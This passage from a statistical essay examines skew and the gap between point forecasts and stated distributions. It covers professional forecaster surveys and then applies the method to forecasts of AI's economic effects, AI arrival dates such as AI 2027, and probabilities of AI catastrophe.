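where MSE is the mean squared error. The slope is therefore above one half only if the stated means are more accurate than the point forecasts. In the 267 cases from Clements's 2008 study in which the growth forecast was above the bounds, the two errors were 0.61 and 1.31. If the gaps in those cases were typically 0.8 to 0.9 points, the slope was close to zero.

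That estimate comes from at most 15 annual growth figures, and small samples seriously weaken this test. The standard error of β is roughly the standard deviation of the forecast errors divided by the product of the standard deviation of the gaps and the square root of the number of outcomes. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gaps have one of 0.2 points, and there are 40 outcomes, the standard error is 0.79. A true slope of 1 could then easily produce an estimate anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5. The analyst would need about 200 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of telling a slope of 1 from zero.

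Everyone in a round forecasts the same outcome, so each additional forecaster adds less information than an independent observation would, and standard errors must allow for this. The analyst should not add a separate constant for each round, because it would absorb the outcome and leave only the differences between forecasters.

Careless answers also distort the slope. Random errors in the histograms push it towards zero, while random errors in the point forecasts push it towards 1 because the point forecast appears on both sides of the equation. If A types 3.5% instead of 2.5%, both sides fall by one percentage point, so the histogram seems to have predicted the error in the point forecast.

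Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?*, applied the same idea to central banks, which often publish a central forecast and a statement about the balance of risks. An upward risk commonly implies that the bank expects the outcome to be above its central forecast. In the journal version, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2012) report no significant connection between the inflation risks that the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank announced and their later forecast errors, at any horizon from zero to eight quarters. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to act on such risk statements, but the test is weak and could miss a useful signal. An institution's official view of the risks may also differ from the beliefs of individual forecasters.

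The regression can't test the skew of a forecaster who always reports the mean, but the analyst can still relate the accuracy of each histogram to its shape. Kenny and colleagues did this for the ECB SPF and found that neither skew nor the amount of probability in the tails contributed significantly to accuracy.

The average errors in Clements's 2025 study make the growth histograms look slightly better. The table shows the average outcome minus each forecast, in percentage points, for US SPF forecasters who had not revised the forecast since the previous quarter. The figures are constants from regressions covering 1981 to 2019.

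| Forecast | Outcome minus point forecast | Outcome minus histogram mean |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, current year | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Growth, next year | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Inflation, current year | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Inflation, next year | −0.26 | −0.45 |

Growth in the following year was on average well below the point forecasts. The histogram means were lower than the point forecasts, which closed about a quarter of the gap. Inflation also came in below the point forecasts, but the histogram means were above them and so were further off. However, the sample ends before the inflation surge of the early 2020s, and a few years like those could change the conclusion about whether an upper tail was justified.

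### Which answer is worse when they conflict

Clements concludes from the 2025 study that inconsistent pairs generally reflect a poor histogram rather than a poor point forecast. If so, a gap between the two is weaker evidence of skewed beliefs, because the histogram tail that produces it may be a mistake.

Part of the evidence is a comparison of accuracy. This table gives the median error size in percentage points, which is the square root of the median squared error in the study.

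| Survey and target year | Growth: point / histogram mean | Inflation: point / histogram mean |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, next year | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.66 |
| Fourth quarter, next year | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| First quarter, same year | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
| Fourth quarter, same year | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.20 |

By the fourth quarter, the histogram means are clearly worse, although a mean calculated from bins one point wide is unlikely to be accurate to 0.1 points. At the longer horizons the differences are small, and a median error is a poor way to judge a skewed histogram. For example, the earlier expert sees an 80% chance of 2.5% growth and a 20% chance of −1%. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, the median error is zero for a forecast of 2.5% and 0.7 points for the mean of 1.8%. The mean is closer to the outcome in recession years, but the size of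 the errors in those years doesn't affect the median error.

Clements's second comparison is more convincing. It sets consistent and inconsistent pairs from the same survey against each other, so both face the same outcome. It scores the histograms with the ranked probability score,

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Yₖ)²

where Pₖ is the forecaster's running total up to bin k, and Yₖ is 0 for bins below the outcome and 1 from the outcome's bin upwards. Lower scores are better, and probability in a neighbouring bin costs less than probability far away. The next table shows how much lower the RPS and the squared error of the point forecast typically were for consistent pairs. An asterisk marks differences that are significant at the 5% level.

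| Survey and target year | Growth: histogram | Growth: point | Inflation: histogram | Inflation: point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, next year | 11% | 28%* | 15% | 16% higher |
| Fourth quarter, next year | 37%* | 21% | 39%* | 4% higher |
| First quarter, same year | 35%* | 19% | 57%* | 21% |
| Fourth quarter, same year | 93%* | 21% | 90%* | 32% |

For the current year, consistent pairs have much better histograms, but their point forecasts are not significantly better, as Clements concludes. In the top row, which covers first-quarter forecasts of next year's growth, the point forecasts in inconsistent pairs are significantly worse, but the histograms are not. The case against the histograms is therefore weakest at the horizon where skewed beliefs are most plausible, since this is where growth forecasts most often exceed the bounds on the mean and where reporting the mode of a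 skewed distribution best explains the excess.

Histograms with a lower tail also tend to score badly in a sample with few recessions. If A moved the 5% probability from the lowest bin to the bin from 2% to 3%, the RPS would improve from 0.26 to 0.19 in a year of 2.5% growth but worsen from 1.86 to 2.09 in a year of −0.5% growth. The score is fair over a long enough period, but four decades contain only a handful of recessions.

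For gaps late in the year, it seems sensible to suspect the histogram first. For gaps in forecasts of the following year, the evidence doesn't justify blaming either answer in advance, and the forecaster's own record is a better guide.

### The ECB's indicator in 2026

The ECB calculates its balance-of-risks indicator for the panel as a whole, by subtracting the average point forecast from the mean of the average distribution. For inflation two years ahead, the ECB reported 2.00% and 1.96% in the first quarter of 2026, so the indicator was

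2.00 − 1.96 = +0.04 percentage points

The gap, which has the opposite sign, was −0.04. The ECB described this as a small upside risk to the point forecast but a balanced risk to its 2% target, because the mean of the distribution was exactly on target. "Upside risk" can mean that inflation may exceed the forecast or that it may exceed the target, and the indicator measures only the first.

investingLive's *ECB forecasters slash growth and raise inflation outlook as energy shock bites* (2026) reported that inflation risks tilted to the upside in the second quarter, after an energy shock. The ECB's third-quarter release, published on 24 July, described inflation risks as tilted somewhat upwards for 2026 and more balanced after that, with near-term growth risks on the downside. For the indicator, it gave only the shares of respondents whose answers implied upside, balanced or downside risks,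 not a single value.

A value of 0.04 is too small to show much. The survey's inflation bins are half a point wide, so probabilities with a midpoint mean of 2.00% are consistent with any mean from about 1.75% to 2.25%. Changes in the indicator are more informative than its level as long as the bins stay the same, but the ECB moved the bin edges by a quarter of a point in late 2024. Until then, 2% was the edge between two bins. A forecaster who was sure of 2.0% and put 100% in the bin starting there would have had a midpoint mean of about 2.25% and an apparent upside risk of 0.25 points. In the new layout, 2% is in the middle of a bin, so the same forecaster would show no apparent upside risk.

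The indicator can also have the wrong sign if some respondents give only a point forecast. The first-quarter survey had 62 responses. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 respondents gave both answers, with an average point forecast of 2.02% and an average histogram mean of 2.00%, while the other 12 gave only point forecasts, averaging 1.70%. The average point forecast would then be 1.96% and the indicator would be +0.04, although the respondents who gave both answers saw a downside risk of 0.02. Including only respondents who gave both answers avoids this problem.

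### What averaging does to skew

With matched pairs, the panel's indicator is the average of the individual differences, because the mean of an average distribution is the average of the means. Opposite differences still cancel, so if half of the panel has a difference of +0.6 and the other half −0.6, the indicator is zero, as it would be if nobody saw any risk. The shares of respondents on each side, as in the ECB's third-quarter release, distinguish these two cases.

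Skew doesn't average so neatly. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ, variance σᵢ² and third central moment sᵢ (the top half of the third-moment coefficient), the average distribution has the third central moment

average of sᵢ + 3 × average of σᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄) + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)³

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Only the first term is the skew that individuals reported. The other two arise from disagreement about the mean, which is how an average of symmetric histograms can be skewed.

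Disagreement can also hide skew that every forecaster reports. Suppose eight forecasters hold the six-bin distribution, with a mean of 1.9% and a third-moment coefficient of −1.06, and two optimists hold the same distribution shifted up by 3 points. All ten distributions are skewed downward, but their average has a coefficient of +0.07 and looks symmetric. If the optimists' distributions are shifted up by 4 points instead, the coefficient rises to +0.45, and the average suggests upside risk that no forecaster reported.

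Vansteenberghe gives a similar example and concludes that researchers should calculate skew separately for each forecaster and then average the results. The average skew doesn't show what the point forecasts represent, so researchers still have to examine the gap between each forecaster's two answers.

### Asymmetry Coherence

Even when calculated correctly, the skew of individual histograms may be mostly noise. Vansteenberghe measured it in the ECB SPF using the percentile measure, with P25 and P75 in place of P10 and P90. The panel's average skew for inflation did not differ significantly from zero in 92 of 111 survey rounds, while the average forecast differed significantly from the 2% target in 96. Forecasters who expected higher inflation reported slightly more upper skew, but this relationship explained only about 1% of the variation in skew between individual histograms.

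Vansteenberghe's solution, Asymmetry Coherence (AC), uses the central forecast to decide how seriously to take the skew. It starts from two numbers for each round: the distance of the panel's median forecast from the target, and the average skew. It then divides each by its usual spread over time and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. With Q and A as the two rescaled numbers, the index is

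AC = (Q + A)/2 × (1 + QA)/2

The first part averages the two signals. The second part is a weight, which is above one half when they have the same sign and below one half when they conflict. If the median forecast is well above target, with Q = 0.6, the index varies with the skew as follows:

| Rescaled skew (A) | Average of Q and A | Weight | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| +0.3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
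| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| −0.6 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The case for this filter is that coarse histograms contain many accidental tails, and a tail is more credible when the same forecasters' central view leans in the same direction. In Vansteenberghe's simulations, the index recovered the true direction of risk better than skew alone or a simple average of the two signals. The euro area series is also plausible, with a persistent downside signal when interest rates were near zero and a strong upside signal early in the inflation surge.

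But the filter discounts skew that opposes the central forecast, which may be the skew users most need to know about. An expert who expects a good year but fears a recession has a central forecast above normal growth and a tail on the low side. Vansteenberghe's growth version of the index compares forecasts with estimated potential growth. If potential growth is 1.3%, Forecaster A's median of 2.1% is above it while A's skew is negative, so the two signals largely cancel. Yet A's point forecast is above the mean because of that lower tail.

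Such cases are common. In 47% of the individual histograms in the inflation data, the skew pointed up when the forecaster's own median was below the target, or down when it was above. If skew were pure noise, the figure would be about 50%, so the closeness of the two supports Vansteenberghe's view that skew is unreliable. The two signals agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, so their agreement is not strong evidence that a particular tail is real.

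The table also shows that the index is 0.15 even when skew is zero, because the median is above target. Over the euro-area sample, the index's correlation with the median component is 0.92, but its correlation with average skew is only 0.53. The index mostly reflects where forecasters expect inflation to be, so it can't replace a measure of skew in the study of gaps.

To check whether the filter is justified, an analyst could use outcomes to run the regression test separately for histograms whose skew agrees with the central forecast and for those whose skew opposes it. If the slope were near 1 in the first group and near 0 in the second, it would be right to discount the opposing tails. With one panel and four rounds a year, collecting enough outcomes would probably take decades.

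## Applying the method to AI forecasts of growth and arrival dates

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects concern 2030 or later, so analysts can't yet score them against outcomes. They can still work out what each number means, measure the skew of the stated distributions and check whether one person's answers are consistent with each other. The most useful survey for this purpose is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which collected percentiles for several quantities in the American economy, along with forecasts that assume different rates of AI progress.

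### What the survey asked

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts the researchers contacted completed it. They received an hourly fee and could win prizes for well-argued explanations, but neither the fee nor the prizes depended on the accuracy of their forecasts.

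The survey described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days.
- In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and robots do household chores faster and more reliably than most people.

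Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast average annual real GDP growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49. The survey collected 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid-scenario forecast, but only the 50th for the slow and moderate scenarios.

Asking for the 50th percentile removes most of the uncertainty about which statistic a point forecast represents. Respondents might still have entered their most likely value out of habit, and their answers wouldn't show this. Unlike in the US SPF, the point forecast is part of the stated distribution, so the analyst has no independent number to compare with the mean and has to measure skew from the percentiles instead.

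The economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5%. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other organisations, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. These nine forecasts are baseline figures, which may leave out both an AI boom and a severe recession. Some of the difference could come from comparing a median with baselines rather than from greater optimism among the economists.

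### Skew in the growth forecasts

For each group, Karger and colleagues report the median of the members' forecasts at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. This table shows the percentile measure of skew calculated from those figures for 2045–49.

| Group | Rapid scenario: P10 / P50 / P90 | Skew | Unconditional: P10 / P50 / P90 | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0 / 3.5 / 7.0 | 0.17 | 0.4 / 2.5 / 5.0 | 0.09 |
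| AI experts | 2.3 / 5.3 / 9.3 | 0.14 | 1.2 / 3.0 / 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Superforecasters | 1.0 / 4.0 / 7.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 / 2.5 / 5.0 | 0.25 |
| General public | 2.5 / 4.5 / 7.1 | 0.13 | 1.0 / 3.0 / 5.0 | 0.00 |

None of the values is negative, which fits a modest upward skew, with a small chance of very fast growth. For the economists in the rapid scenario, P90 is 3.5 points above the median and P10 is 2.5 points below it.

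The differences between groups are too fragile to interpret. Economists and superforecasters gave the same P10 and P90 in the rapid scenario, so the half-point difference in their medians explains all of the difference in skew. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited, but did not weight the other groups' answers. Before weighting, the economists' median was 4.0%, the same as the superforecasters'. If the economists' P10 and P90 were also 1.0% and 7.0% before weighting, their skew was zero, like the superforecasters'.

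Sampling error matters even more. The 95% confidence interval for the economists' P90 runs from 5.0% to 8.0%. If the other two percentiles stay fixed, the skew is −0.25 at the lower end and 0.29 at the upper end.

A group's median percentiles can also have a different skew from every individual in it. Here are three invented experts:

| | P10 | P50 | P90 | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 3% | 4% | −0.33 |
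| Expert 2 | −2% | 3% | 7% | −0.11 |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 6% | 10% | −0.11 |
| Median of each column | 1% | 3% | 7% | +0.33 |

All three experts have lower skew, but the bottom row has upper skew. Its P10 comes from Experts 1 and 3, its median from Experts 1 and 2, and its P90 from Expert 2, so it doesn't describe any one expert's beliefs. To find out whether economists see upside risk, an analyst would again have to calculate each person's skew separately.

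Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's percentiles and averaged the curves. For growth they used normal curves, which discard any skew that a respondent reported, but disagreement between respondents can still skew the average. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29 under the rapid scenario, the averaged curve has a P10 of 1.21%, a median of 3.38% and a P90 of 6.42%, which gives a skew of 0.17. The medians of the reported percentiles for the same question (1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%) give a skew of only 0.02. The 0.17 reflects differences between economists and cannot be used to tell whether any one of them has skewed beliefs.

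The averaged curves are also limited because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating. For AI experts in the rapid scenario, P90 reaches that cap in both periods. At least a quarter of these experts gave a median of 10% or more for 2045–49, so each of them put at least half their probability at or above the cap. If someone sees a 10% chance of growth averaging 20%, the cap lowers that person's mean by one percentage point. The cap does not affect the reported percentiles in the table above.

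At the other extreme, survey respondents were told to enter −100% if they thought the question would become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ceased. Suppose an economist starts with a distribution whose mean is 3.5%, then adds a 2% chance of such a catastrophe. The mean falls to 0.98 × 3.5 − 2 = 1.4%, while the median hardly changes. The P10 would be slightly lower, but nobody could tell from it that the economist had included a catastrophe. Asking directly for the probability of such a risk is more informative than asking for either the mean or three percentiles.

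Labour force participation may also have a long tail. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario as 45.5% to 61%. Their median was 55%, so the skew is −0.23. These figures suggest that participation is more likely to fall well below the median than to rise well above it, though the caution about group medians also applies here.

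### Rebuilding an average from the scenarios

The scenario forecasts offer another way to look for skew. If a person's beliefs are consistent, the mean of the unconditional distribution equals the average of the scenario means, weighted by the scenario probabilities. The survey did not ask for means, but the medians can stand in for them. For economists in 2045–49:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6%

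The economists' unconditional median was 2.5%, so the gap is −0.1. Taken literally, a median below the mean indicates upper skew. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | −0.1 |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% | −0.7 |
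| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | −0.1 |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |

A gap of 0.1 is too small to interpret, because many respondents round to the nearest half point and the 95% confidence interval for the economists' unconditional median runs from 2.1% to 3.0%. The calculation also combines average probabilities with median growth rates, which come from slightly different groups of respondents.

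Even perfect data would show little here, because the scenario medians are close together compared with the uncertainty within each scenario. Suppose one economist held exactly these beliefs, with a symmetric bell curve for each scenario. The reported percentiles imply standard deviations of roughly 1.7 points in the slow and moderate scenarios and 2.3 in the rapid one. The mean of the combined distribution would then be only about 0.04 points above the median. Doubling the probability of the rapid scenario to 28%, and reducing the other two proportionally, would raise the weighted average only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

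Using medians in place of means may hide some skew. A common way to estimate a mean from three percentiles is to weight P10 by 30%, P50 by 40% and P90 by 30%. For the economists' forecasts under the rapid scenario, this gives a mean of 3.8%, compared with a median of 3.5%. Since that scenario has a weight of only 14%, using the mean raises the overall average by 0.04 points. The slow and moderate scenarios matter more because their combined weight is 86%, but respondents gave no tail percentiles for them. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the forecasts are for 2045–49, so even the slow scenario includes futures in which AI takes off in the 2030s. If the means in those two scenarios were 0.3 points above the medians, the overall average would rise by about 0.26 points.

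The AI experts' gap of −0.7 looks more substantial, and its direction is what one would expect from people who see some chance of an economic transformation. But the 95% confidence interval for their unconditional median runs from 2.5% to 4.5%, which includes the weighted average of 3.7%. AI experts also disagree widely, with the middle half of their unconditional medians between 2.1% and 5.5%. When opinions differ that much, the group medians can be inconsistent with each other even if every expert's own forecasts are consistent. Doing the calculation separately for each person would be much more convincing.

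### The checks and the revisions

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on the answers. They emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, explained the problem and invited them to reconsider. They said nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief. People who spent substantial time on this could receive another $50.

The first check compared the weighted average described above with the unconditional forecast, and flagged an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the unconditional forecast. A person with an unconditional forecast of 2.5% would pass unless the average was above 15% or below −10%. The check could catch typing errors, but it would not have prompted anyone to remove an ordinary gap caused by skew.

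The second check required the unconditional median to lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. Consistent beliefs always pass this check, however skewed they are. For any growth rate below the lowest scenario median, less than half of the probability in each scenario lies below that rate, so less than half of the total probability does too. The same reasoning applies to rates above the highest scenario median. The researchers excluded answers that failed this check only if the respondent had not corrected them, and they excluded no answers for failing the other checks.

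Two other checks are more worrying for anyone studying tails. One flagged people whose forecasts did not rise or fall steadily from the slow to the rapid scenario, and the other flagged people who disagreed with more than 85% of the sample about the direction of AI's effect. Someone who thinks moderate progress would raise growth but rapid progress could end in disaster might fail both. One economist in the survey described a risk that people would lose control of AI, which could reduce growth to zero. Respondents could keep flagged answers, but an email saying that a forecast looks unusual puts some pressure on them to conform.

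Karger and colleagues also published the results from before the checks. The economists' unconditional medians were 2.5% before and after. In the rapid scenario, their median for 2025–29 fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for 2045–49 fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The public's medians in the rapid scenario fell by similar amounts, from 3.8% to 3.5% and from 5.0% to 4.5%, although the researchers did not contact the public. Excluding inconsistent answers can therefore produce shifts of this size without any persuasion by email.

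All seven checks used only the medians. Karger and colleagues also compared the spreads of the fitted curves and found a further problem. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. That scenario alone contributes 0.4 × 4² = 6.4 to the overall variance, so the overall standard deviation must be at least 2.5 points. If the person's unconditional forecast implies a standard deviation of 2, these figures can't all be right. Between 11% and 21% of economists' answers had this problem, depending on the question. Either the economists' beliefs were inconsistent or the fitted curves had the wrong shape. The wrong shape is quite possible for growth, because those curves had to be symmetric.

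### Arrival dates and the chance of "never"

Surveys also ask when AI will reach some milestone. If a forecaster gives any positive probability to "never", the usual gap between a point forecast and the mean is not usable, because "never" has no date to average. The mean is then undefined, or infinite if "never" is treated as infinitely far away.

Percentiles still work when an expert thinks a milestone may never arrive, but only up to the total probability that it arrives. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050, a 75% chance by 2100 and a 25% chance of never arriving. P10 is 2030 and the median is 2050, but there is no P90, because the probability of arrival never exceeds 75%.

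Leaving out "never" and describing only the dates on which the milestone could arrive makes the forecast conditional on arrival. The conditional median is the date by which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 37.5%, half of the 75% chance that the milestone ever arrives. If the cumulative probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, that date is about 2044, six years before the unconditional median. A forecast of "2044, if it happens" and one of "2050" can therefore come from the same beliefs.

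Date distributions usually have upper skew because a future milestone can't arrive before today but can be delayed for centuries. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives one person's quartiles for the time between AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. The quartiles are 1, 4 and 10 years. With quartiles in place of P10 and P90, the percentile measure is (10 + 1 − 8) / 9 = 0.33.

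That result depends on measuring time in years. If we take logarithms of the three waiting times first, the skew changes sign to −0.20, because four years is four times as long as one year but ten years is only two and a half times as long as four. Both scales are valid, so positive skew in years is weak evidence that a forecaster is especially worried about delays. Comparing forecasters on the same scale is more informative.

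### Asking for years or for probabilities

The answers can also depend on whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tried both in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They asked when an AI system would exist that has experiences such as seeing, or feeling pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave a probability for each of three years, and others gave a year for each of three probabilities. The median answers were:

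| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The researchers' dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100 give a skew of (2100 + 2030 − 2 × 2050) / 70 = 0.43. The public's dates give only 0.11 because the public gave an earlier year for a 90% chance.

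However, the two question formats produce different upper tails. Researchers asked for the probability that AI will have experiences by 2100 typically said 70%, while those asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90% typically said 2100. The public's answers are further apart, at 60% by 2100 in the first format and 90% by 2075 in the second. An analyst who had only the second set of answers would conclude that the public is fairly sure AI will have experiences within about 50 years.

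The centre of the distribution was more stable. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the dates at which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.88).

The missing "never" option probably explains much of the disagreement in the tail. Dreksler and colleagues say its absence may have made the year forecasts earlier and less reliable. When a separate question asked for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% has no correct year to enter for a 90% chance, yet the form required one. This affects at least half of the public, so 2075 is a poor estimate of the public's P90, and the skew of 0.11 is also unreliable.

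The average year is misleading even without "never" answers. The researchers' median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but their average was 2101 because some gave very distant dates. For a 90% chance, the public's average year (2282) was later than the researchers' (2254), but the public's median was earlier.

A better format would ask for the probability by each of several years and, separately, the chance of "never". The analyst can read the percentile dates from the answers and report "no date" for any percentile that has none. Forecasts of subjective experience would still not be easy to check. In both groups, the median respondent saw only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had it.

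### AI 2027: the most likely year and the median

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses human ability. The year in the title was closer to the forecasters' mode, though many readers took it as the date by which the group expected this to happen.

An invented distribution, from someone forecasting at the start of 2026, shows the difference:

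| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 22% | 72% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 16% | 88% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 12% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but this forecaster sees a 73% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of that year. The median is the end of 2029. The mode normally comes before the median when a distribution has a long upper tail, so a forecaster can honestly name 2027 as the most likely year and still bet against arrival by then.

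In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. The scenario's date therefore stayed the same while changing from roughly Kokotajlo's median to roughly the team's mode.

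In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had delayed their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, but a reader who sees only the headline and two dates can't know that the dates are different statistics.

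The forecasters had moved their medians, but by less than that comparison implies. The table gives their medians for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does.

| | Median, April 2025 | Median, January 2026 | Change in median | Apparent change from 2027 |
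|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

Measuring from the scenario's date more than doubles the apparent delay in Lifland's forecast. Some articles made this worse by attributing the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

The website's default forecast was also a third kind of statistic: the output of the project's computer model when each of its many uncertain inputs is set to its median. The project notes that this output can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, independently of the other. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so median inputs give a total of 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4,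 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7.

A median can also move later without any bad news about AI. If 2026 ends and the milestone in the invented distribution has not arrived, the 10% for that year is ruled out and the remaining 90% becomes the whole distribution. The new median is the date that splits that 90% in half, which is early 2031 if the probability for 2030 to 2034 is spread evenly. The median has moved more than a year later just because time has passed, while the mode is still 2027. The effect is small if the forecaster saw little chance of arrival in the year that passed, so it may not explain much of the change in Kokotajlo's or Lifland's medians.

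The forecasts soon moved in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported medians for a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates can't be compared directly with those in the table, which are for a later milestone, AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

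By August, the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed and in early 2028 at 60%. Uncertainty about speed itself creates upper skew in arrival dates, because going 15 points slower adds more time than going 15 points faster saves. Something that would take two years at the scenario's speed takes 2.2 years at 90%, 2.7 years at 75% and 3.3 years at 60%.

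A third forecaster on the team gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The median is therefore before 2030, but that date alone would not show the 20% probability that remains after January 2035.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. The team admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this and that some members were already making that assumption. The conditional median can be much earlier than the unconditional one. Suppose the invented distribution above assumes full speed, and the forecaster also sees a 20% chance that governments will block the milestone for decades. The unconditional median is then the date by which the full-speed distribution reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is late 2032,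 almost three years after the conditional median.

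## Applying the method to probabilities of AI events

Many of the best-known AI forecasts concern yes/no events, such as whether AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who gives such an event a 10% chance has stated a whole distribution, with 10% on yes and 90% on no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.10, the same as the probability. The forecaster has given no separate point forecast to compare with that mean, so the method can't measure a gap between them.

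A gap can arise only if the forecaster also gives a distribution over probabilities, meaning weights on different possible values for the event's probability. Here is an invented expert's distribution for an AI catastrophe:

| Possible probability | Weight | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 38% | 20% | 7.6% |
| Sum | 100% | 10.0% |

The mean is 10%. The median is 5%, because the running total of the weights passes 50% there.

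If this expert gives a single probability for the catastrophe, only the mean is consistent with the weights. The overall chance of an event is the sum of its chance in each case times the weight on that case, which is the total of the last column. If the weights are right, the mean also has a lower expected squared error (0.0900) than an answer of 5% (0.0925).

An expert who answers 5% has reported the median, so the gap is −5 percentage points. A negative gap normally occurs with upper skew, which these weights have.

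An answer of 15% gives a gap of +5 points, but the median and the two most heavily weighted values are all below the mean, so the expert can't have arrived at 15% by reporting one of them. The mismatch therefore doesn't show skew and needs another explanation. The expert may have been thinking of a world in which AI advances quickly, or may have raised the figure because underestimating a catastrophe seems worse than overestimating it.

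For small probabilities, it helps to report the ratio of two estimates as well as the difference between them. The economist Ezra Karger explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, using results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it about 0.3%. These estimates differ by less than 3 percentage points, but the expected damage is about ten times higher under the experts' estimate. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

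### Whether distributions over probabilities mean anything

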